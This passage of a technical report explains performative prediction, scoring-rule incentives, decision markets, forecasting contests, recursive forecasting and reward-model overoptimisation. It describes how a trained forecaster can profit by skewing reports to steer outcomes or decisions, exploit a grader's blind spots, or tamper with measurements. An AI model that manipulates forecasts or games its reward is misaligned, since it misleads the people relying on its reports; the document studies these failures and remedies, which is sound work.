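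Under the Brier reward, a report of 50% has the highest expected loss. If p is the reported probability and q is the true probability given that report, the expected loss is still q(1 − q), the uncertainty of the outcome, plus (p − q)², the penalty for misreporting. Here q = 0.1 + 0.8p, so the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

| Published risk | True risk that follows | Uncertainty | Misreporting | Expected Brier loss |
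|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.192 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the misreporting term. The agency also controls how uncertain the outcome is, and it gains far more by making the outcome predictable than it loses by being ten percentage points off. It scores equally well by publishing 0% or 100%, although the firm will probably survive after the first report and fail after the second. The log score also rewards false reports. Under it, the agency scores best by publishing about 4% or 96%, which produce true risks of about 13% and 87%.

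Perdomo and colleagues named this phenomenon performative prediction in 2020. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule has cases where the only fixed point is not the best report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best report is almost never a fixed point.

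A forecast with much less influence can still be well off. If the true risk rises by α for each unit increase in the report, the best report under the Brier reward satisfies

q − p = α(½ − p),

as long as α is below ½ and the best report lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2 and the fixed point is 20%. The best report is then 10%, and the true risk is 18%. If a warning instead leads people to take precautions, α is negative. With α at −0.2 and the same fixed point, the best report is about 24% and the true risk about 19%. So for risks below 50%, a forecaster gains by understating a risk that its forecasts increase and overstating one that they reduce.

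Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, randomly generating how each forecast influenced the outcome. The best-scoring list of probabilities was an average distance of 0.10 from the true one. Real forecasts may have much more or less influence than the simulated ones.

Even an honest forecaster may have to choose between several fixed points, which are forecasts that would be accurate once published. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers react so that a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. The expected Brier loss of an honest report is p(1 − p), or 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The score therefore gives the AI no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though the bank would probably survive if the AI reported 10%.

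For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report as close to the truth as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. No proper rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. The penalties in the two-outcome rules also vary exponentially, so an error near one probability might cost a forecaster millions of dollars, while the same error near another costs a few cents. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with two outcomes.

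### Would training teach a model to do this?

That depends on how training uses the outcome. Suppose the agency publishes one of a model's reports, waits a year, and scores four rollouts against what happened to the firm. The published report has already affected the firm's risk, so the scoring favours whichever rollout is closest to the resulting risk. After a published 20%, that risk is 26%. Publishing 26% next time produces a risk of 30.8%, and each further round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind, which treat the outcome as given while improving the report, end at or near a fixed point under suitable conditions.

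The incentive to manipulate can still arise in other ways. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might search possible reports for the one with the highest expected score. Selection among competing models could also favour those whose forecasts made events more predictable, even if none had learned to do so deliberately. A model trained only on historical questions might behave differently once it can influence the answers.

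One remedy is to hide the forecast from the people it would affect until the outcome is known. If the firm's default risk is 30% when nobody sees a forecast, the best hidden forecast is 30%, but publishing that figure would raise the risk to 34%. A model trained on hidden forecasts learns to predict what happens when nobody sees its forecasts, which may not be what its users need. Forecasting over short periods is a partial alternative. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasts that covered periods too short for policy changes to have much effect.

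Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the misreporting. Suppose the agency publishes the same risk p for n similar firms, which default independently, and a share o of them default. The penalty is

(p − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in o, so the penalty averages exactly (p − q)². In the table above, 50% would then have an expected penalty of zero, and both extremes would have one of 0.01. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each forecast, so it can't be used for a single election or bank run.

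### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Decisions based on a forecast can do harm while the forecast looks increasingly accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with the best forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

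The survival rates below are invented. The example has two equally large groups of patients, all of whom received radiotherapy before the centre adopted the model. The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Before the model | After the model |
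|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score of the original forecasts | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, and both accuracy measures improve. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

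Calibration changes in this example, because patients who received a 40% forecast now survive only 20% of the time. But a change in calibration doesn't show whether the model did harm, since a model that led doctors to save more patients would also become miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either their treatment decisions stayed the same or the changes had no effect on outcomes. The proof covers a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature.

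Retraining the model on the new data would hide the problem, because the model would then predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and appear well calibrated, while the harmful policy stayed in place. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

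The centre would have learned more from two forecasts for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without. Such conditional forecasts can also solve the problem of self-defeating forecasts. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast of 80% then prevents the wave and a forecast of 20% allows it, so no single number is correct. A pair of forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, is correct. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts solve the problem in general only if the conditions account for every way the forecast affects the outcome.

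### Forecasts that steer decisions

Conditional forecasts create a new problem, because only one option is carried out and only its forecast can be scored. Suppose a company asks for the chance of success of two projects and funds the one with the higher forecast. Project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. An honest forecaster gets A funded and has an expected Brier loss of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A forecaster who reports 5% for A and 10% for B gets B funded and has an expected loss of only 0.09. The company can't check the false forecast for A, and the forecasts it does check will be well calibrated.

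As Hudson explains, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead a single forecaster to reveal the best option.

A similar problem arises in lending, because a loan the bank declines has no outcome. Suppose the bank lends when the reported default risk is 10% or less, and gives the model zero reward for declined loans. The Brier reward is negative on average for any loan with an uncertain outcome, so the model does best by reporting high risks and getting every such loan declined. If the bank adds one point to every scored forecast, the model instead gains by understating some risks. For a loan with a 20% risk, an honest report still receives zero because the bank declines the loan, while a report of 10% gets it approved and receives 1 − 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.83 on average. Adding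 a constant wouldn't change the model's best report if the bank scored every forecast, but it does here because the bank scores only approved loans.

One solution is to choose at random. The company gives each project some chance of selection, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the project it selects, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes. If it picks A 95% of the time, the expected penalty is

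0.95 × (loss on A / 0.95) + 0.05 × (loss on B / 0.05),

which is simply the loss on A plus the loss on B. The forecaster can no longer gain by changing the selection probabilities, so honesty about both projects is best.

But funding the worse project 5% of the time lowers the company's average chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. Chen, Kash and Ruberry found that strictly rewarding honesty about every option requires a positive chance of choosing each one, including disastrous ones. If the company reduced that chance to 0.1%, it would multiply the score by 1,000 whenever it funded the worse project, and Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

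Another solution gives the forecaster a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that the rules that work amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project. Suppose each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the company offers shares at every price from 0 to 1. A forecaster who believes that A has a 60% chance of success buys every share priced below 0.60, which reveals the belief. The profit from buying up to a price of p is

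py − p²/2,

where y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 otherwise. This equals half the Brier reward plus half a point for success. The expected profit is 0.18 if the forecaster recommends A and 0.005 if it recommends B, so the forecaster wants the company to choose A and also to know its true chance.

The company learns less from this approach when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it can then strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended project, not about, say, the chance of a total loss. Adding a reward for forecasting that chance accurately would favour projects whose losses are easy to predict. The company also has to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in many settings.

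Boeken and colleagues found that a company can reward some accuracy if it knows that the projects differ in value by more than a certain amount. It pays for the chosen project's value and adds an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount, so that no gain in accuracy can make up for recommending the worse project. If two projects might be almost equally good, no bonus is small enough to be safe.

Some methods don't base the forecaster's reward on the project's result. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having forecasters predict a signal that the decision-maker will receive whatever it decides. For example, they might forecast the result of the company's own review of a project, and the company can score that forecast whether or not it funds the project. However, the forecasts are only as useful as the review.

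Hudson proposes making two forecasters compete, with each receiving its own score minus the other's. The company takes the more favourable forecast for each project and funds the project with the best one. If both forecasters report 5% for A, the company funds B and each gets zero. But if one switches to its honest forecast of 60%, the company funds A, and the honest forecaster beats the other by an average of 0.3025, the square of the 55-point gap between their reports. An agreement to underrate A is therefore unstable, because either forecaster can gain by breaking it.

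Hudson tested this with small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. The artificial environment let training exploit the forecasts' effect on which action was chosen. Under ordinary scoring, the networks became better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the actions overall, and the benefit to the user soon stopped rising. Under competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit kept improving. Competitive training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not.

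### Prizes for the top rank

Many forecasting contests use a proper scoring rule but give a prize only to the forecaster with the best score. Suppose three people forecast one loan with a true default risk of 20%. One reports 20%, another 0% and the third 100%. The person who reported 0% wins if the borrower repays, and the person who reported 100% wins if the borrower defaults. The person who reported 20% cannot win, even though that report has the best expected score.

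Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain that forecasters can often improve their chance of first place by reporting extreme probabilities. For a forecaster who cares only about the prize, a poor score is no worse than second place, so there is reason to gamble. If most competitors report similar probabilities, a forecaster who wins with an unusual one also avoids sharing the win.

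Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of five questions about numerical quantities, with a perfect forecaster and 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The last two figures come from the most successful distortions tried, so luck may have inflated them slightly. The advantage of distorting one forecast became much smaller after about ten questions.

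Sempere and Lawsen also found a flaw in how Good Judgment Open and related sites calculated scores. The sites weighted a forecaster's Brier score by the share of a question's lifetime that the forecasts covered, but they counted the lifetime only up to the day the question was resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. Those two weeks are the question's whole lifetime if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't, so an early error counts 26 times as much when the event happens. This has the same effect as weighting defaults more heavily in the previous section, and the formula there gives a best early report of 74% for this 10% risk. Sempere and Lawsen get the same number and show that using the question's scheduled length would make the rule proper. The company behind Good Judgment Open told them that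 it knew of the flaw and that its in-house platform for top forecasters used a proper rule.

Where a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, forecasters can also improve their rank by skipping hard questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 does better to skip any event with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing information. Most of Metaculus's ten leading forecasters commented on fewer than one in six of the questions they forecast, and one top forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that prize tournaments were a reason to comment less.

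Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. With three forecasters, the chance of winning could be one third of

1 + own score − average score of the other two,

where each score is the negative of the Brier loss. A forecaster's chance rises in proportion to their own score, so the honest report gives the best chance of winning. In the loan example, the perfect forecaster's chance rises from zero to about 45%. The person who reports 0% has a 43% chance, and the one who reports 100% has 13%. Witkowski and colleagues designed a selection mechanism that rewards truthful reports and proved that its chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows. With few events, such a lottery will often give the prize to someone else.

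Developers who choose models by leaderboard face a related problem, even if no model is trying to win. Suppose a developer tests 51 models on ten events, each with a true probability of 50%. One model reports the true probability every time and has a Brier score of 0.25. The other 50 are guessers that report 10% or 90% at random. A guesser beats the honest model if its reports fall on the correct side of 50% for at least eight of the ten events, which happens 5.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 50 guessers beats the honest model is 94%. So the developer would probably deploy a guesser, whose expected Brier score on new events is 0.41.

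With 100 independent events, the chance that any guesser wins falls below one in a thousand. A leaderboard is therefore useful only if it has enough independent questions for the number of models it compares. During training, developers should reward a model's score rather than its rank.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Developers sometimes have to reward a forecast long before its outcome is known. For example, a bank that issues a 30-year mortgage cannot wait until the loan ends to train its model. If a grader judges long-range forecasts as soon as the model makes them, the model may learn to make those forecasts impressive to the grader, even if it has learned to be accurate on short-range questions.

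In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, Arun proposes a method called recursive forecasting. It is meant for a model that can forecast well but mainly cares about rewards it will receive soon. The post uses an election on 7 November as its example:

1. On 7 August, the developer asks the model what it will predict on 7 September about its own October forecast of the election.
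2. On 7 September, the developer asks what the model will predict on 7 October, and uses the answer to score the August forecast.
3. On 7 October, the developer asks who will win, and uses the answer to score the September forecast.
4. After the election, the developer scores the October forecast against the result.

Suppose the model gives one candidate a 40% chance in August, 46% in September and 55% in October, and the candidate wins. If the penalty is the squared difference between each forecast and the next, or between the last forecast and the outcome, the penalties are 0.0036, 0.0081 and 0.2025. The developer can apply each penalty within about a month of the forecast.

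The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. The October forecast is scored against the actual result, so the best October forecast is the candidate's true probability of winning at that time. The September forecast is scored against the October forecast, so the best September forecast is the average of the possible October forecasts. If new polls are equally likely to move the October forecast to 30% or 70%, the September forecast should be 50%, which is also the candidate's true chance in September. The same reasoning applies to August. The argument requires a scoring rule that rewards reporting the average, as squared error does and absolute error does not.

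Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that also adjusts earlier estimates toward later ones. Its update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) is the next one, r is any reward received in between, γ is the discount on future rewards and α is the learning rate. In the election example, r is zero before the result and γ is 1, so the estimate moves part of the way toward its successor. With α at 0.1, the August estimate would move from 40% to 40.6%. Temporal-difference learning uses this process to make a system better at predicting. Arun's main aim is to give a capable model a reason to use the ability it already has, so the method might work even before any training on the chain. The post presents no experiment that tests this.

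The chain must end in a real outcome. Otherwise, a model could report 0% every month and receive a perfect score each time. Arun therefore limits the method to questions where developers will still control the rewards and can trust the measurement when the outcome is known. For example, a model asked to forecast an AI takeover might give whatever answer it expects the AI systems in control afterwards to reward. The model must also believe that the developer will carry out the later steps.

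Forecasts can still change outcomes under recursive forecasting. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will keep to cautious deployment schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up, and each company speeds up in response, making the forecast come true. Arun also warns against training another AI system to obtain favourable forecasts, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements behind them.

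Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose a penalty on high reports lowers each best report by one percentage point under the Brier reward (λ = 0.02 in the previous section's formula). If the true risk is 20%, a single forecast would be 19%. In a chain of 12 monthly forecasts, each forecast predicts the next one, which is already too low, so the first would be 8%. With the same λ, the first forecast would be about 16.5% under the log score.

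Arun expects training to correct such a bias if it comes from the model's own preferences, because each biased forecast misses its target and loses reward. But if the grader penalizes high reports at every step, further training will reinforce the bias.

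## Theory and laboratory measurement: how a proxy reward parts from the true objective

If a grader gives lower marks to high risk estimates, the model's estimates will keep falling for as long as training lasts. The grader's mark is a proxy reward, and theorists have worked out when such a reward can mislead. Since 2022 researchers have also measured how far a model can be optimised against a proxy reward before it gets worse at the true objective.

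### Almost any two rewards disagree somewhere

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a forecaster, it sets how often each loan file leads to each possible report. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

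J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their main theorem covers any environment with finitely many situations and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is also in the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy the same value, they must be equivalent, which means they rank all the policies identically. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that depend only on the current situation, and also to just those within some margin of the best or just those that are almost deterministic.

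Suppose a loan has a true default risk of 20%, and a model may report 5%, 20% or 60%. The true reward is the Brier reward, which averages −0.18 for a report of 5%, −0.16 for 20% and −0.32 for 60%. A grader gives a mark of 1 to the report of 20% and 0 to the other two. If the model must always give the same report, the grader never marks a worse report above a better one, although it gives 5% and 60% the same mark. But language models sample their answers, so a model can mix reports. A model that reports 20% half the time and 60% the other half earns a higher average mark than one that always reports 5% (0.5 against 0), even though its average Brier reward is worse (−0.24 against −0.18).

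Mixing has this effect because average reward is linear, meaning that a mixture's reward is the weighted average of its parts' rewards. The possible mixtures of the three reports form a triangle, and each of the two rewards rises in a single direction across it. Unless the two directions are the same, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies is finite, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which fails, for example, when every policy is a mixture of the same two reports. The policies then lie on a line, so any proxy that isn't constant ranks them either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order.

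The same paper extends the argument to world models, which predict what each action will lead to. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in reality. Exploitability is almost unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward on a finite set don't guarantee a safe world model. A company that chooses projects by forecasting their results therefore has a similar problem, even if it values those results correctly.

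Unhackability is a very strict requirement. Even the Brier reward and the log score are a hackable pair, because they rank some wrong reports differently, although the honest report is best under both. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts disagreements about behaviour that training would never find, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. An accuracy reward can still meet the requirement if the model cannot influence the outcomes. The expected Brier reward then differs from −(p − q)², where p is the reported risk and q the true risk, only by an amount that doesn't depend on the report. The two are therefore equivalent, which the theorem allows.

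### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. Suppose a grader's score for a risk forecast is the forecast's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average quality of forecasts with a score of s is

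s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = s / 2.

A top score of +2 therefore implies a quality of +1 on average, and luck accounts for the rest. Choosing higher scores still improves forecast quality, but by only half as much as the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it with Bayes' rule, which here means halving the score.

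This reassuring result depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. Suppose the grader adds 10 points to a random 1% of forecasts and scores the rest exactly. A score of +2 then implies a quality of +2, but a score of +10 almost always belongs to an average forecast, with a quality of 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution (how often very large errors occur) determines whether optimising a measure too hard is useless or harmful.

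Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose a lender's past borrowers with one, two and three credit cards defaulted at rates of 8%, 6% and 4%. A straight line through those figures reaches zero at five cards. A lender who looks for the lowest predicted risk will therefore pick applicants with five cards, though the records contain nobody like them and some may hold that many because they are short of money. Here the model was too simple, but Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply.

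In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing the thing it used to indicate. Borrowers with savings accounts may default less because they have money to spare. If a lender scores applicants partly on having an account and then makes everyone open one, the applicants who lacked one get better scores but are no less likely to default.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone else, with different goals, exploits the proxy. A loan broker paid for each approval might learn that a risk score counts only the past year's missed payments, and delay a client's application until the last missed payment is more than a year old. Banks have a similar opportunity when they supply the risk estimates used to set their own capital requirements.

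### The 2022 measurements

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a proxy continues. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model, a network trained to score answers as people would. They called it the gold model, had it stand in for people, and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

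1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.
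4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

To measure how far optimisation had changed the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable the optimised model's answers are under it than under the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. They defined a distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted two curves:

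Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score, with the original model at zero. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of distance before any decline, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks with further optimisation. Both coefficients depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data.

Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, leaving no net gain from the optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Meanwhile the proxy score keeps rising, so someone who watches only the proxy cannot see the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that it still fitted.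 Their reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. If errors are well-behaved, regressional Goodhart alone would never make the gold score fall, so they think extremal Goodhart mainly explains the decline.

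All the models in this experiment belonged to the GPT-3 generation, so a developer today cannot use the curves' coefficients to decide when to stop training.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one, starting from a simple selection problem. If answers vary in quality like draws from a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. A larger choice helps, but less and less. A set of M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, which limits how large the informed choice can be. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

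σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and a developer who continues risks overoptimising.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and used best-of-n to find the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve. They then compared four curves relating that peak to M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak and one based on log M for 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. The curves based on √M and M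 accounted for 80.3% and 57.1%. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than all three alternatives.

The fits of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract come from the tests with error-free labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, the fits were about 95% to 96%. The rewards were visibly skewed in the four prompts the researchers examined, unlike the normal distribution in the theory.

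These results agree with the 2022 finding that the gain initially grows with the square root of the KL divergence. They also suggest that more data would help only modestly. If the best achievable gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They did not train a language model against their proxies, so their results may not carry over to an actual training run.

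### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can also optimise against a proxy without changing a model's weights, by selecting among its answers or rewriting its instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these two methods with changing the weights, using theory, published cases and a small calculation with five possible outputs. In the calculation, the proxy gives its highest score to a poor output that the model rarely produces. The table, computed from Wahi's figures, shows the average rewards under best-of-n, which selects the answer with the highest proxy score from n samples.

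| Answers sampled | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection from eight samples usually picks a good output, but a set of 1,000 almost always includes the rare bad one, which is then selected. A flexible reweighting of the outputs, which stands in for training the model's weights, peaked at a true reward of 0.67 and fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting. A more restricted family of changes, which stands in for prompts, finished at 0.60 because it could not put all the probability on the bad output.

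The restricted family was not always safer. When Wahi moved the proxy's largest error to the most common output, the true reward under best-of-n began to fall at the second sample, and the restricted family finished at 0.04. Optimising the prompt can therefore do as much damage as training if the proxy's error is close to the outputs the model already tends to produce.

This complicates the use of KL divergence as a measure of danger. Gao and colleagues had already warned against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning changed the model much more than best-of-n did for a similar gain. Wahi gives an example in which the set of policies extending further from the starting model has the smaller maximum gap between proxy and true reward. Limiting KL divergence still provides some protection, because if the proxy's errors span a range of width w, the gap can grow by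 at most w√(KL/2). With w equal to 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the growth to 0.1, but at a divergence of 2 the limit is 1, the full width of the range, so it adds no protection.

Wahi's five outputs are invented, but the paper also describes a case from a production system, in which a judge model graded the reasons that another model gave for its findings. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge rewarded, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The case involved only one system and no controlled comparison, so it cannot show how often prompts raise pass rates without improving precision.

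### Remedies for a flawed reward model

One remedy is to average several graders' scores. In the earlier example, where quality and error have equal variance, a score of +2 from one grader implied a quality of +1. If four graders make independent errors, an average score of +2 implies a quality of +1.6. But graders trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. If half of each grader's error variance is shared by all four, an average of +2 implies only about +1.2, and adding more such graders would raise that to at most about +1.3.

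A pessimistic reward also penalises disagreement among graders. Suppose four graders give one forecast 7, 7, 7 and 6, and another 10, 10, 5 and 3. The second has the higher average, but a developer who uses the lowest score as the reward prefers the first. This makes it harder for a model to raise its reward by exploiting one grader's blind spot. The pessimism applies to the quality of the forecast and is no reason to report a higher risk.

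Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and pessimistic rewards reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in their paper's title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Zhu and colleagues gave theoretical support for pessimism by showing that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour.

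Another approach assumes only that the proxy is correlated with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* measures this correlation, r, on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training, and penalises the new policy for moving away from that behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that is consistent with r. They prove that the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least

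rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's. Suppose training raises P to 0.8 with a χ² of 1. If r is 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.28 of its standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.12, so the policy may have become worse. The guarantee also fails if the new policy does things the reference policy never did, because the correlation then places no limit on how bad they might be.

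Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated environments. It achieved better worst-case rewards than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, and its average rewards were higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations. Much of the comparison concerns the worst case their method trains for, so some advantage there was to be expected.

Penalising KL divergence during training is common, but it helped little in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, where it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Collecting new labels as the model changes looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k, but they left testing this to later work.

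### Graders and automated resolvers

When a grader marks a forecast before its outcome is known, the mark is a proxy for the score the forecast will eventually earn. The grader may favour detailed reasoning, many sources or moderate figures because good forecasts in the past had those features. A model trained on the marks can then learn to produce these features more often without becoming more accurate. Marks and accuracy may rise together at first, as in the 2022 experiment, which would give the developer misplaced confidence in the grader.

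Forecasting has an advantage here because some questions resolve quickly. A developer can set some of these aside, score the model's forecasts on them with a proper scoring rule, and stop training when that score starts to fall, regardless of the grader's marks. The developer can also use these questions to estimate r, the correlation between marks and real scores. But that estimate applies to short-range questions and to the model before training, and the grader may be much worse at judging a forecast about the next 30 years.

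Many developers also use a language model as a resolver, to read the news and record what happened. A resolver that errs turns even an accuracy reward into a proxy. Suppose it misses a fraction m of the events that occur and wrongly records a fraction f of those that don't. If the true risk is q, the resolver records an event with probability

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that the resolver will record the event. The table is for a hypothetical resolver that misses 30% of events and wrongly records an event in 1% of the cases where none occurred.

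| True risk | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 14.8% |
| 60% | 42.4% |

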